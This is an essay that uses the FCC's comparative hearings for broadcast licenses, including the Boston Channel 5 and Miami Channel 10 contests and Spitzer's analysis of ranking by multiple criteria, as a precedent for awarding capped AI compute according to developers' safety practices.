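# FCC comparative hearings for broadcast licenses as a precedent for awarding AI compute on merit

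## Broadcast licenses, compute licenses and the problem of choosing among applicants

A comparative hearing was a trial-like proceeding in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the United States agency that regulates radio and television, chose the best of several applicants for a broadcast license. The FCC and its predecessor used the method from 1927 until the 1990s. Applicants competed on their backgrounds, plans for the station and promises rather than on how much money they bid. Critics called the hearings slow, arbitrary and open to political favoritism, and Congress replaced them with lotteries for some services and later with auctions. Under a newer proposal, a government would limit the computing power available for AI and give larger shares to developers with better safety practices. Its officials would also have to rank applicants on merit for something scarce and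 valuable.

### Interference and the radio acts

If two stations within range of a radio receiver transmit on the same frequency, the receiver picks up both signals and the listener may not be able to follow either. Weak stations far apart can share a frequency, but only a limited number of stations can operate in any one area at once.

When Congress passed its first general radio law in 1912, it presumed there would be room for everyone. The Secretary of Commerce therefore issued licenses on request and had no authority to refuse one, as Krasnow and Goodman explain in *The "Public Interest" Standard* (1998). Broadcasting began in 1921, and the U.S. Supreme Court described what followed in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), a case about the FCC's rules for radio networks. By November 1925 almost 600 stations occupied all 96 channels of the broadcast band, and the Secretary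 had 175 applications for more. He tried to fit everyone in by limiting power and hours of operation, until a federal court in Illinois ruled in April 1926 that he had no power to do so. In July he gave up and asked the stations to regulate themselves. Almost 200 new stations went on the air before February 1927, and existing ones changed frequency or raised their power at will. According to the Court, so many stations were broadcasting that none could be heard.

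The U.S. Congress responded with the *Radio Act of 1927*, which created a Federal Radio Commission of five members. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent, one from each of five regions and no more than three from the same party. None could have a financial interest in radio. A license let its holder use a channel but not own it, and a broadcasting license lasted at most three years. Applicants had to waive any claim to a frequency based on earlier use, and a holder could transfer a license only with the government's written consent. The commission was to grant an application if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". If it could not conclude this from the application, it had to offer the applicant a hearing.

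The Communications Act of 1934 transferred these powers to the new seven-member FCC and left the radio provisions largely unchanged.

Interference means that someone must have exclusive use of a channel in a given area, but this doesn't explain why the government should choose that person on merit. The working rule before 1927 was first come, first served. The economist Thomas Hazlett, a longtime critic of FCC licensing, cites his own and others' research suggesting that this rule worked well in the early 1920s. On that view, Congress could have enforced the existing claims and let stations buy and sell them. In *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (1998), Hazlett calls the hearings that Congress chose instead socially wasteful and politically charged.

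### Three decisions under one vague standard

*FCC Licensing* (Blake 1994), an essay by a lawyer with thirty years of practice before the agency, describes three decisions that regulators make, in order, before a station goes on the air. Allocation determines what a band of frequencies is for, such as television, cellular telephones or taxi dispatch. Allotment, which only some services need, determines where the channels go, such as whether Channel 9 will operate in Baltimore, Washington or Richmond. Assignment determines who receives the license. Comparative hearings, lotteries and auctions are all methods of assignment, the decision that the compute proposal would reopen.

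The same public interest standard governed all three. Senator Clarence Dill, who co-wrote the 1927 Act, later recalled that the drafters were struggling to find a standard when a young lawyer on loan from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator, suggested the phrase his agency used. Dill thought it "sounded pretty good". Krasnow and Goodman, who retell the story, trace the wording to an 1887 Illinois railroad statute.

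The phrase "convenience and necessity" lost much of its meaning when it moved from railroad regulation to broadcasting. Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, pointed out in a well-known 1962 critique of the agencies that a railroad regulator applying it had a fairly clear question to answer, which was whether the region needed another line. In broadcasting, almost nobody doubted the need for the station. The dispute was over who should run it, and the phrase offered almost no guidance on that. Louis Caldwell had complained more bluntly in 1930 that the drafters could hardly have found a phrase that meant less and still satisfied the Constitution.

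In a 1928 statement, the Radio Commission said the test was comparative, not absolute. Most applicants would give the public some service, but those who gave the least had to make way for those who gave the most. A year later, in a dispute among three Chicago-area stations, it said that when two stations sought the same frequency, the one with the longer record of continuous service had the advantage. If their programming differed substantially, however, the station with the better programs won, so the commission still had to decide whose programs were better.

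In the 1943 network case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim that the public interest standard was unconstitutionally vague. It asked how, if the public interest covered only technical matters, the FCC could choose between two applicants who both had the money and engineering to run a station. Krasnow and Goodman (Goodman worked for the broadcasters' trade association) praise the standard's breadth because it let the agency adapt as the industry changed. But *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation* (Brotman, 2017) finds that Congress, the courts and the FCC had been unclear about the standard's meaning for decades. Both assessments can be right, because breadth helps an agency write general rules for a changing industry but does little to tell two qualified applicants in advance what will decide between them.

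### Why the FCC had to compare

For some years the FCC could avoid comparing rival applicants by granting one application and leaving the other applicant to argue its case afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945).

In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1230 kilocycles. In May, before the FCC had acted, Ashbacker Radio applied to move its station in nearby Muskegon from 1490 kilocycles to 1230. The FCC found that the two stations would cause each other "intolerable interference". Lawyers call applications mutually exclusive when the agency cannot grant them all. In June the FCC granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and, on the same day, set Ashbacker's for a hearing. It maintained that it had not denied Ashbacker anything, since the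 company could still show at the hearing that its plan would serve the public better.

Justice William Douglas, writing for the Court, had to reconcile two rules in the same section of the 1934 Act. The FCC could grant an application without a hearing, but it had to offer one before denying an application. Douglas reasoned that when granting one application ruled out the other, the loser's right to a hearing became "an empty thing". One issue set for Ashbacker's hearing was how much the two stations would interfere with each other, which the FCC had already decided against the company. With Fetzer holding the permit, Ashbacker was also in the same position as a newcomer trying to displace an established broadcaster. The Court therefore required the FCC to hear both applicants before granting either application.

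Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented. He presumed that the FCC had studied both applications carefully, and he objected to courts imposing their own procedures on an agency that Congress had created to work differently. The delays of later decades partly support his objection, though he had no good answer to the practical disadvantage that Douglas described.

The ruling covered only procedure, requiring the FCC to compare rival applicants without telling it how. It rested on a statute in which Congress had given each applicant a right to a hearing, and the Court declined to say whether that was wise. A legislature writing a compute law could leave that right out. If it included one on the 1934 model, the agency would have to compare rivals even if the drafters hadn't planned for it. Such a law would also need a deadline for rival applications. The Court noted that the FCC apparently had none,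 and Ashbacker, which won the case, had filed second.

### The stages of a hearing

A contested case began with written applications, in which each applicant swore to its citizenship, character, finances, technical ability and plans for the station. When applications were mutually exclusive, the FCC designated them for hearing and listed the issues the hearing would settle. Applicants could petition to add issues, and many did. According to KPMG's *History of the Broadcast License Application Process* (2000), a study for the FCC, in disputes over character one applicant usually accused another of a lack of candor about its finances, business dealings or arrangements for the station.

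An administrative law judge, an agency official formerly called a hearing examiner, then heard the evidence. As late as 2020, the FCC described many of its hearings as similar to civil trials, with live testimony, cross-examination and an initial decision by the judge. For most of the period, the judge had no settled list of criteria to apply, because the FCC did not publish one until 1965.

The loser could appeal within the agency. Until 1961 the commissioners had to review every initial decision to which a party objected, and to hear oral argument if anyone asked for it. Congress then allowed them to delegate the work, and in August 1962 a Review Board of four senior staff members, later five, began hearing the appeals. The Board had to follow existing policy rather than make its own. Cases about renewing or revoking a broadcast license bypassed it and went straight to the commissioners.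 In *Review Boards in the Administrative Process* (1969), Freedman judged the Board's decisions to be of high quality, partly because its members had read the briefs. He cites a 1960 report to President-elect Kennedy in which James Landis, a former regulator, found that the officials responsible for decisions at the federal agencies rarely read the briefs.

A party that lost before the Board could ask the commissioners to review the case, and they could refuse without giving reasons. The party could then go to the federal court of appeals in Washington. Blake estimates that the whole process often took more than a decade, but he gives no count of cases, so the figure is an experienced practitioner's impression.

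Blake also writes that once applicants knew what the FCC rewarded, they arranged their ownership and promises to match. Soon they all looked alike, and the FCC had to find differences where it could. In one case, an applicant gained an advantage by promising more restrooms than its rival.

### A free license with a resale price

The winner of a hearing paid nothing for the channel. Hazlett describes this as a bargain in which the holder accepted duties to the public in return for a free license. The Radio Commission did draw up a schedule of fees in 1929, based on a station's power and hours, but Congress never enacted it. The FCC imposed its own fees in the 1970s, and the courts made it refund the money.

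A license was not legally property, but its holder could sell the station and transfer the license with the FCC's consent, and an active market developed. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001) calls the result a windfall at the public's expense. Kwerel and Strack worked for the FCC and were arguing for auctions, but the incentive they describe, to spend money pursuing a license, exists because licenses were free and could be resold. Suppose a license would resell for $10 million and four equally matched applicants want it. Each has a one-in-four chance, worth $2.5 million, and so has reason to spend up to that amount on lawyers, engineers and lobbying. Together they could spend the license's entire value without producing any broadcasting. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending money to win a privilege without producing anything of value.

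Congress changed the method of assignment in steps. The dates below come from Hazlett and, for commercial broadcasting after 1993, from the FCC's *Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1998).

| Period | Most non-broadcast licenses | Full-power commercial radio and television |
|---|---|---|
| 1912–1927 | First come, first served | First come, first served |
| 1927–1984 | Comparative hearings | Comparative hearings |
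| 1984–1994 | Lotteries (authorized in 1981) | Comparative hearings, frozen after a 1993 court ruling |
| 1994–1997 | Auctions | Hearings still frozen |
| From August 1997 | Auctions | Auctions |

### The same problem with compute

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A compute cap is a legal limit on the total available for a given use, such as training the most capable ("frontier") models. A cap has an effect only if it is lower than the amount developers would otherwise use, so the regulator cannot
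 meet all of their demand. For example, three developers might each want 50 units under a cap of 100. The shortage would come from the law, whereas physics limits the number of radio stations in a city, but the regulator would be in much the same position. Setting the cap's size and scope resembles allocation, while dividing the capped compute among developers is assignment.

One way to divide the capped compute is a safety-conditioned compute license, which lets a developer use a share that depends on its safety practices. A regulator might look at how a developer tests models for dangerous abilities, protects them from theft, or monitors them in use. A minimum standard would not be enough, because if all three developers met it, they would still want 150 units when only 100 were available. The regulator would have to decide which developers were safer and how much more compute they should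 get as a result. The Radio Commission announced the same kind of comparative test in 1928, based on "public interest" instead of "safety". The shares would also be very valuable, so developers would spend heavily to win larger ones. Some of that money would pay for real safety work, and how much would depend on what the regulator could measure.

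## Boston's Channel 5 and the weighing of many criteria

The contest for Channel 5 in Boston ran from 1954 to 1972. The FCC chose a winner three times, picking the company WHDH in 1957 and 1962 and Boston Broadcasters in 1969. The case changed course sometimes because of new facts, such as private lunches with the FCC's chairman, and sometimes because the same facts were given different weights.

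### The 1957 decision

Boston had two commercial television stations in 1954, both affiliated with national networks, when the FCC took up applications for a third. Four applicants remained when it decided. WHDH ran AM and FM radio stations in Boston and belonged to the Herald-Traveler, which published a morning, an evening and a Sunday newspaper. Greater Boston Television and Massachusetts Bay Telecasters were new companies that existed only to win the channel. DuMont Laboratories was a national maker of broadcasting equipment with television stations in other cities.

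In January 1956 a hearing examiner recommended Greater Boston. According to the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals in *Massachusetts Bay Telecasters, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1958), he put great stress on diversification, the FCC's preference for applicants who owned few or no other media. The commissioners overruled him in April 1957 and chose WHDH.

Silberberg (1969) goes through the FCC's decision factor by factor in *The Federal Communications Commission and Comparative Broadcast Hearings*. The table turns that account into rankings, where 1 is best and a range means the FCC did not clearly separate the applicants. "Integration" is the degree to which a station's owners would also manage it.

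| Factor | WHDH | Greater Boston | Massachusetts Bay | DuMont |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local residence | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 4 |
| Civic participation | 3 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 4 |
| Broadcasting experience | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 1 |
| Integration | 1–2 | 3 | 1–2 | 4 |
| Past broadcast record | 1 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 3–4 | 2 | 3–4 |
| Diversification | 4 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3 |

The FCC found no substantial differences in programs, studios, equipment or staff. It gave Greater Boston a demerit because the company's proposed general manager had concealed his disbarment. The examiner had known about this, but thought the man's fifteen years of good work since then mattered more.

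Choosing a winner from these rankings requires deciding how much each row counts, and the FCC had no fixed rule for that. Its chairman, George McConnaughey, told a senator in 1956 that it would be inappropriate to spell out the relative importance of the criteria and that the FCC had to look at the facts of each case. In 1957 the FCC chose WHDH for its "overall strength", especially its local record and experience, while conceding that Greater Boston or Massachusetts Bay would have done more for diversification. Commissioners Rosel Hyde and Robert Bartley dissented because they thought diversification should have decided the case.

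The FCC could have changed the winner by weighting the factors differently, without changing its findings about the applicants. To illustrate this with a scoring method the FCC did not use, suppose that first place on a factor earns three points, second place two, third place one and last place none, and that tied applicants split the points. If all seven factors count equally, WHDH wins with 13.5 points, followed by Massachusetts Bay with 12.5, Greater Boston with 9.5 and DuMont with 6.5. If diversification counts double, Massachusetts Bay beats WHDH by 15 points to 13.5. If it counts triple, Greater Boston also beats WHDH.

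Massachusetts Bay did at least as well as Greater Boston on every row of the table, yet neither the examiner nor any commissioner favored it. Some of the examiner's findings differed from the commissioners'. For example, he preferred Greater Boston's proposed managers to those of Massachusetts Bay, even with the disbarment. He therefore disagreed with the commissioners partly about how good each applicant was and partly about what should count most.

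An applicant could gain as much from a rival's weakness as from its own strength, and the parties spent much of their effort attacking each other. Greater Boston pointed out that congressional committees had criticized the business ethics of a Massachusetts Bay officer. It also raised an antitrust judgment against a shoe machinery company whose chairman was president of the Herald-Traveler. In January 1957 the Boston Globe tried to join the case, alleging that Robert Choate, the president of WHDH, had threatened to use Channel 5 to put the Globe out of business. Choate denied it. The FCC turned the Globe away because the paper had waited more than a year after the examiner's recommendation, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that decision.

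### Lunches with the chairman

WHDH went on the air in 1957 while Greater Boston and Massachusetts Bay appealed. In July 1958 the court found nothing unlawful in how the FCC had weighed the applicants. But it sent the case back because a congressional investigation of regulatory agencies had revealed that Choate and a principal of Massachusetts Bay had each met Chairman McConnaughey privately while the case was pending. An ex parte contact is an approach to a decision-maker about a pending case without the other parties present.

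*Greater Boston Television Corp. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (D.C. Cir. 1971) describes two lunches that Choate arranged with McConnaughey, the FCC chairman. At the first, in the winter of 1954–55, Choate only wanted to size up the new chairman. The second took place in the spring of 1956, after the examiner had recommended Greater Boston but before the commissioners heard argument. Choate tried to hand McConnaughey a draft amendment to bills in Congress that would have limited the FCC's diversification policy, the greatest threat to WHDH's application. McConnaughey refused to discuss it and later told a House committee about the attempt.

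A special examiner, the former Pennsylvania Supreme Court justice Horace Stern, held a hearing on the lunches. He concluded that Choate had not improperly tried to influence the Boston case and that the award should stand. On the same evidence, however, the FCC found in July 1960 that Choate had attempted a "pattern of influence", although it thought it unrealistic to conclude that he had swayed McConnaughey. It reached similar conclusions about Massachusetts Bay. The FCC set aside the award and ordered a new comparison, but let WHDH keep broadcasting under a temporary authorization so that Boston would not lose a service. The new issue at this stage was the two companies' private contacts, and the FCC left the weights of the criteria for the next round.

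### A four-month license

DuMont withdrew, so the FCC had three applicants to compare in September 1962. It counted the private contacts equally against WHDH and Massachusetts Bay, and treated Greater Boston's concealed disbarment as roughly comparable, so the new facts barely changed the comparison. The FCC kept its 1957 findings and again chose WHDH, which one commissioner in the majority called "the least undesirable of the three demerited applicants". This time, however, the FCC explicitly gave diversification less weight, reasoning that the Herald-Traveler's holdings mattered less in a city with many independent newspapers and stations.

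Newton Minow, now chairman, dissented. He objected to rewarding WHDH over Greater Boston, the only remaining applicant that had not made improper contacts. He also argued that ownership of Boston's newspapers had become more concentrated. In 1957 the Herald-Traveler had published two of the city's eight papers. One of the others had since closed, and the remaining five belonged to only three competitors. Minow therefore thought diversification deserved more weight, but the majority gave it less. Hyde, who had voted against WHDH in 1957, now voted for it.

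The FCC gave WHDH a license for four months instead of the usual three years, so WHDH would soon have to apply for renewal, and anyone could then file against it. Massachusetts Bay dropped out, while most of Greater Boston's shareholders returned through a second company, which the FCC later disqualified. Two new groups of prominent Bostonians, Boston Broadcasters and Charles River Civic Television, also applied. A charitable foundation would own Charles River.

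Appeals from the 1962 decision were still pending when Choate died, and in April 1964 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back again. Choate's civic activities and his part in managing the company had earned WHDH credit, while his lunches had counted against it, so his death might change the comparison in either direction. A new examiner, Herbert Sharfman, took evidence on the effect of the death and found in 1966 that it had made no material difference.

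### The license changes hands

Sharfman recommended renewing WHDH's license. He thought the company would have had no chance on the traditional criteria, because it belonged to a newspaper and its owners had little to do with running the station. But it had a record of operating a station, and its rivals' promises were "just so much talk".

In January 1969 the commissioners adopted nearly all of Sharfman's findings of fact but reached the opposite result, awarding the channel to Boston Broadcasters by three votes to one. The main change was in how they weighted the criteria. The FCC's *In the Matter of WHDH, Inc* (1969) applied a 1965 policy statement that made diversification a primary goal and disregarded any past record that was merely average. By its own terms, the statement did not cover challenges to existing license holders, but the FCC applied it to this one anyway. The FCC judged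 WHDH's record to be average, which removed the company's best argument, and ranked it "a poor third" on diversification. It also gave WHDH a demerit because control of the company had passed to new presidents without the FCC's approval. Sharfman had thought it unfair to blame WHDH for this, since no precedent had established that it needed approval.

Bartley, one of the two dissenters in 1957, wrote the 1969 opinion. Hyde abstained, saying that he had voted once on each side and that the choice was no easier the third time. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson joined the majority only because it needed his vote to act. He welcomed an independent local owner but wrote that he felt "no passion" about which challenger won.

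The FCC still had to choose between Boston Broadcasters and Charles River. Boston Broadcasters had promised to fill 36.3 percent of its 160.5 weekly hours with live local programs, compared with 28.5 percent for Charles River and 22 percent at WHDH. The FCC gave Boston Broadcasters a slight demerit for not showing that it could keep that promise. Charles River also received a slight demerit, because the tax rules for charities might limit what its station could say about politics. The two demerits cancelled out. Boston Broadcasters won largely on integration. Six of its shareholders, who would together hold about 20 percent of the stock, planned to work full time at the station. Charles River offered one, with 4.9 percent of its nonvoting stock.

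Commissioner Robert E. Lee dissented. Like the majority, he accepted the findings of fact, but he thought they required a renewal. They also disagreed about an incident in which the Herald-Traveler held a draft crime commission report for four or five days, while its broadcasters learned of the coming story only around midnight before the newspaper printed it. The majority thought the owner had put its newspaper's scoop ahead of its listeners. Lee thought the incident could equally show that the newspaper and the station operated independently.

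Broadcasters feared that the ruling put stations worth $3 billion at risk, and in January 1970 the FCC adopted a separate approach for challenges to existing license holders. The D.C. Circuit affirmed the award to Boston Broadcasters that November. Judge Harold Leventhal wrote in the opinion that an agency could change its policies but had to give reasons showing that the change was deliberate. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 1971. The D.C. Circuit ruled once more that December, in *Greater Boston Television Corporation* (1971), and WHDH lost the channel in 1972. It had broadcast for about fifteen years without ever receiving a regular three-year license.

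### How rankings can go in a circle

The Boston decisions depended on weights that the FCC never fixed. Rankings on several criteria can also fail to identify a best applicant. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no democratic method of combining individual preferences into a social choice can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Spitzer applied the same mathematics to comparative hearings in *Multicriteria Choice Processes* (Yale Law Journal, 1979), treating each criterion as a voter.

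Suppose an agency prefers one applicant to another if it ranks higher on two of three criteria. With diversification, integration and past record as the criteria, three applicants might rank like this:

| Rank | Diversification | Integration | Past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A beats B on diversification and past record. B beats C on diversification and integration. But C beats A on integration and past record, so every applicant loses to one of the others. If the agency compares them in pairs, the applicant left out of the first comparison always wins, so the order of the comparisons determines the result. If the agency starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A.

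The FCC's 1957 rankings did not contain a cycle of this kind. WHDH ranked above Massachusetts Bay on three factors and below it on two. It led Greater Boston by four factors to two and DuMont by five to two. Boston is therefore an example of unstable weights rather than of Spitzer's paradox, but the FCC's method could have produced a cycle with a different set of applicants.

Spitzer's full argument covers more than cycles. He listed nine conditions and proved that no method of choosing can always meet all of them:

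- The method picks exactly one winner.
- At least three possible applicants are qualified.
- The method can consider any qualified applicant.
- It does not use fixed weights or a common scale to combine the criteria.
- It can compare any two applicants, and it picks the better one.
- No single criterion decides every case.
- The order or grouping of the comparisons does not affect the result.
- An applicant that is worse than another on every criterion cannot win.
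- Two cases with the same rankings have the same result.

Spitzer argued that either the law or the facts of broadcasting imposed each condition on the FCC. In his thesis, *Axiomatic Analysis of Legal/Institutional Issues* (1979), he concluded that "the FCC must use an illegal process". This is too strong. The ban on fixed weights came from the FCC's own policy, which it could have changed by announcing and explaining the change. No court had ruled on the order of comparisons either, and Spitzer inferred that rule from broader ones. His theorem also shows only that some possible set of applicants would lead the FCC to break one of the conditions, not that any particular decision did.

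Spitzer's account of which conditions the FCC was probably breaking is more useful in practice. He suspected it either used hidden rules of thumb as weights or treated similar cases differently, because courts would struggle to detect either. As long as the FCC said the weight of each factor depended on the circumstances, nobody could prove that the weights had changed. He cites a 1973 statistical study by Noll, Peck and McGowan, which found that some qualities the FCC claimed to favor had lowered an applicant's chances of winning a television station.

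If Spitzer is right, the agency has to give up one of the conditions, however good its commissioners are. It could publish fixed weights, decide on a single criterion such as price, or stop comparing applicants and hold a lottery. Spitzer discusses a point scheme from Anthony, an earlier critic of the hearings, in which the applicant with the highest total won. For example, an applicant earned three points for having no substantial media interests and four for an outstanding broadcast record. Spitzer expected that a valuable license would attract several applicants with full marks, so the scheme would amount to a minimum standard followed by a lottery.

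### What the weighing cost in time

Uncertainty about how much weight each criterion would carry made the hearings longer. Spitzer points out that lawyers who could not tell which facts would matter had good reason to submit all of them, and that examiners were reluctant to exclude anything that might prove relevant. By 1969 the record in the Boston case ran to more than 40,000 pages.

Silberberg notes that Boston was the longest case the FCC had ever had, so it is a poor guide to the usual delay. In a proceeding that began in 1989, the FCC estimated that a routine comparative case took three to five years or more after it had designated the applications for hearing, and that complex cases could take much longer. The agency was exploring lotteries at the time, so it had a reason to stress the delay, but it also knew its own caseload. Blake's impression was that the whole process often took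 more than a decade. The FCC's estimate may be lower partly because it left out the time before the agency designated a case for hearing.

By that measure the first Boston decision was fairly quick. The FCC consolidated the applications for hearing in June 1954 and chose WHDH in April 1957, less than three years later. The case lasted another fifteen years because of the private contacts, Choate's death, a new set of challengers and the appeals. WHDH kept broadcasting during that time, so each round of review gave it longer on a channel it might not have deserved. Later cases dragged on too. In 1998 the FCC still had about 150 proceedings waiting, with more than 600 applications between them, and expected its judges to need many years to hear them all.

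### The case for leaving it to judgment

The courts defended the FCC's freedom to decide how to weigh the criteria. In 1958 the D.C. Circuit, quoting one of its own earlier decisions, wrote that choosing among qualified applicants was "basically a matter of judgment, often difficult and delicate". It reasoned that commissioners change, that experience changes their views, and that two opposite opinions about the public welfare can both be rational. The court called such choices political "in the high sense of that abused term" and left them to Congress, the executive branch and the agencies. Its own task was to check that the FCC had considered diversification along with the other factors and had weighed it reasonably. Taking this approach, the same court found no fault with the weighing that favored WHDH in 1958 and affirmed the award to WHDH's rival in 1970.

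This view has considerable merit. No technical test can settle whether a city gains more from a new owner or from an experienced broadcaster, and a fixed formula would only make that choice in advance. Hyde gave another reason in his dissent from the 1965 policy statement, warning that published standards would press applicants into a mold and might discourage better ones from applying.

But the defense does little for the applicants, who could not have known in 1954 which weights the FCC would use in 1969. It also leaves a court with few ways to tell an honest change of mind from favoritism when the agency explains its choice by saying that one applicant was stronger overall. Leventhal himself had doubts about the method, and in a 1969 dissent in another license case he suggested that the FCC might use a lottery, since "luck is not an inadmissible means of deciding the undecidable".

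## Miami's Channel 10 and political influence on license awards

The FCC awarded Channel 10 in Miami to a subsidiary of National Airlines in February 1957, two months before it first chose WHDH in Boston. Three of the four applicants had lobbied commissioners in private, and one commissioner had accepted loans and business income from a lawyer who was helping the airline. The FCC later disqualified those three applicants and gave the channel to the fourth. The scandal led critics to examine other awards more closely, though the evidence of favoritism in those cases was much weaker.

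### The contest for Channel 10

Hearings began in January 1954.

| Applicant | Background | 1957 decision | 1960 decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WKAT | Radio company of Frank Katzentine, a former mayor of Miami Beach | Lost, despite the examiner's recommendation | Disqualified |
| Public Service Television | Subsidiary of National Airlines | Won | Disqualified |
| North Dade Video | Local company whose vice president had chaired the school board | Lost | Disqualified |
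| L.B. Wilson | Cincinnati radio company whose founder spent part of his time in Miami Beach | Lost | Four-month license |

Hearing examiner Herbert Sharfman, who later heard the Boston case, recommended WKAT in March 1955 for its local ties, community work and broadcasting experience. The commissioners overruled him on February 8, 1957. According to Television Digest's *Miami Ch. 10 Decision a Cause Celebre* (1957), Chairman George McConnaughey and Commissioners Doerfer, Lee and Mack formed the majority, while Rosel Hyde preferred L.B. Wilson.

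The FCC explained its choice using its usual criteria. It credited the airline's company with integrating ownership and management, and rated it equal to WKAT and North Dade on several other points, including programs and diversification. It marked down L.B. Wilson because its founder had died in November 1954.

Shortly before the award, Senator Mike Monroney wrote to ask the FCC to wait until it had considered whether an airline eligible for federal subsidies should own a television station. The FCC refused to consider his letter because it was not part of the hearing record. Meanwhile, the applicants' friends had been contacting commissioners privately.

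### Mack and Whiteside

In 1958 a House subcommittee investigated the regulatory agencies. Its chief counsel, the law professor Bernard Schwartz, accused Commissioner Richard Mack of selling his vote on the Miami license for $2,650. The subcommittee fired Schwartz in February after a quarrel over how to run the investigation, and its chairman, Morgan Moulder, resigned. Schwartz then testified that the payment was "common knowledge" and, according to The Miami News, complained that most of the members had done nothing to obtain a commissioner's financial records.

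Later testimony supported much of what Schwartz had said about the money. Time reported that Mack had borrowed at least $2,650 from Thurman Whiteside, a Miami lawyer, since joining the FCC in 1955. In 1953, when Mack was a state regulator in Florida, Whiteside had given him a one-sixth share of an insurance agency, with no written record. The agency paid Mack nearly $10,000 by the end of 1956, and it later sold the airline's television company a policy with a $20,000 premium. Mack made another $4,350 from a company whose stock Whiteside gave him in 1956, though he could not name its officers. These sums total about $17,000, but some of the insurance income must have come before Mack joined the FCC, so the total overstates what he received as a commissioner.

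Whiteside admitted that he had favored National and discussed the case with Mack. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1958) reported his testimony that a lawyer for the airline had offered him $10,000 to work on the application. Whiteside said he had accepted no fee and so had never been "retained", but the former head of the airline's law firm testified that he had been. Television Digest reported that the former head also admitted to the subcommittee that Whiteside's friendship with Mack was a factor in approaching him.

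National's rivals lobbied too. Katzentine enlisted senators. He believed Mack had promised his vote to National, and he visited Mack twice to persuade him to drop the promise. North Dade paid a former FCC commissioner $2,000 to lobby Commissioner T.A.M. Craven and two members of Congress. The former commissioner described his talk with Craven as academic, and Craven did not vote.

Mack denied promising his vote to anyone. He said that he and Whiteside had been friends since he was eight, and that Whiteside had often helped him when he was short of money. He also said that National would have won without his vote. That may be true, since three other commissioners had voted for the airline, but it doesn't explain why the airline's lawyers wanted his friend's help. Mack resigned within days of telling a reporter that he would not.

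Prosecutors charged Mack and Whiteside with conspiring to influence the award corruptly. The first trial ended in July 1959 with a hung jury, eleven to one for conviction. The government dropped the charges against Mack after his health collapsed, and a second trial ended in Whiteside's acquittal. Whiteside testified that Mack had repaid nearly all of $10,900 in loans made over eight years. The money and the private lobbying are well established, but no court found that Mack sold his vote.

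The subcommittee's findings went beyond Miami. Broadcasting Telecasting's *The Interim Report* (1958), a condensed text of the subcommittee's April report, describes companies entertaining commissioners lavishly and installing color television sets in their homes. Some commissioners had claimed government travel expenses for trips on which the industry paid their hotel bills. The subcommittee blamed some of the pressure on the FCC's delays, because cases that stayed open for years gave applicants more time to lobby. It asked Congress to ban private contacts about pending cases, including letters and telephone calls from members of Congress, unless all parties received the same message and the public could see it. It also recommended adopting an ethics code, ending honorariums from the industry and letting the President remove commissioners for neglect or misconduct.

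### Canceling the award

WKAT's appeal was already before the D.C. Circuit when the scandal broke, and in March 1958 the FCC asked the court to send the case back. Horace Stern, the retired judge who also examined the Boston lunches, heard the evidence and in December recommended canceling the award. He found that the lobbying had influenced only one commissioner, Mack, and rejected the claim that Katzentine's friends had merely urged Mack to decide on the merits. But he would have let all the applicants compete again.

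The commissioners went further in July 1960 and disqualified WKAT, North Dade and the airline's company, reasoning that applicants willing to corrupt a hearing lacked the character to run a station. Disqualification was much harsher than the demerits the FCC gave two Boston applicants for their private contacts.

In *Wkat, Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1961), the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision. An applicant's past misbehavior might not prevent an award in other cases if the public needed its service, but the court held that this reasoning did not apply to tampering with the hearing itself. It said that someone who tried this was "fortunate if he loses no more than the matter involved".

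L.B. Wilson won because it was the only qualified applicant left. The FCC had rated its bid lower in 1957 and never showed that Wilson would run the best station. It limited the license to four months so that newcomers could compete for the channel before Wilson was established. National's station stayed on the air until November 1961, more than four years after it opened.

### Sangamon Valley and the rules on private contacts

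The Miami and Boston cases were adjudications, in which an agency decides between named parties, much as a court does. Agencies make general policy through rulemaking, which had looser procedures. The difference mattered because the FCC used rulemaking to decide where to put television channels, and those decisions could be worth as much to a company as a license.

In March 1957 the FCC moved Channel 2 from Springfield, Illinois, to St. Louis. It let Signal Hill, a St. Louis company with a less desirable channel, use the new one temporarily. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Sangamon Valley Television Corp. v. United States* (1959), the company's president, Harry Tenenbaum, had told the commissioners individually that he wanted the channel. He had bought each of them lunch at some point and given each a turkey in both 1955 and 1956. Seven weeks after the deadline for comments, he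 wrote to every commissioner that Channel 2 would reach 166,700 more Illinois homes from St. Louis than from Springfield. His opponents could not dispute the figure because they did not know about the letters. Their own private approaches included a telegram to the chairman and visits by the mayor of Springfield.

The FCC argued that private contacts could not invalidate a rulemaking. The Justice Department disagreed, and the court sided with the department. It held that fairness required an open proceeding, whatever the FCC called it, because the FCC was resolving "conflicting private claims to a valuable privilege". The court also held that a deadline for public comments barred later private ones. It canceled the FCC's decision and ordered a hearing to trace every private contact.

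In 1965 the FCC adopted general rules against private contacts in hearing cases. Under its current rules, nobody may discuss the merits of a "restricted" proceeding, such as a contest between rival applicants, with a decision-maker unless the other parties have notice and a chance to take part. In a "permit-but-disclose" proceeding, which includes most rulemakings, a party may meet a commissioner privately but must file a summary, usually within two business days. The FCC often treats large mergers as permit-but-disclose. The rules give opponents a chance to answer private lobbying like Tenenbaum's, but they rely on people to report their own meetings and don't address a commissioner who favors a friend without being asked.

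### Evidence of wider favoritism

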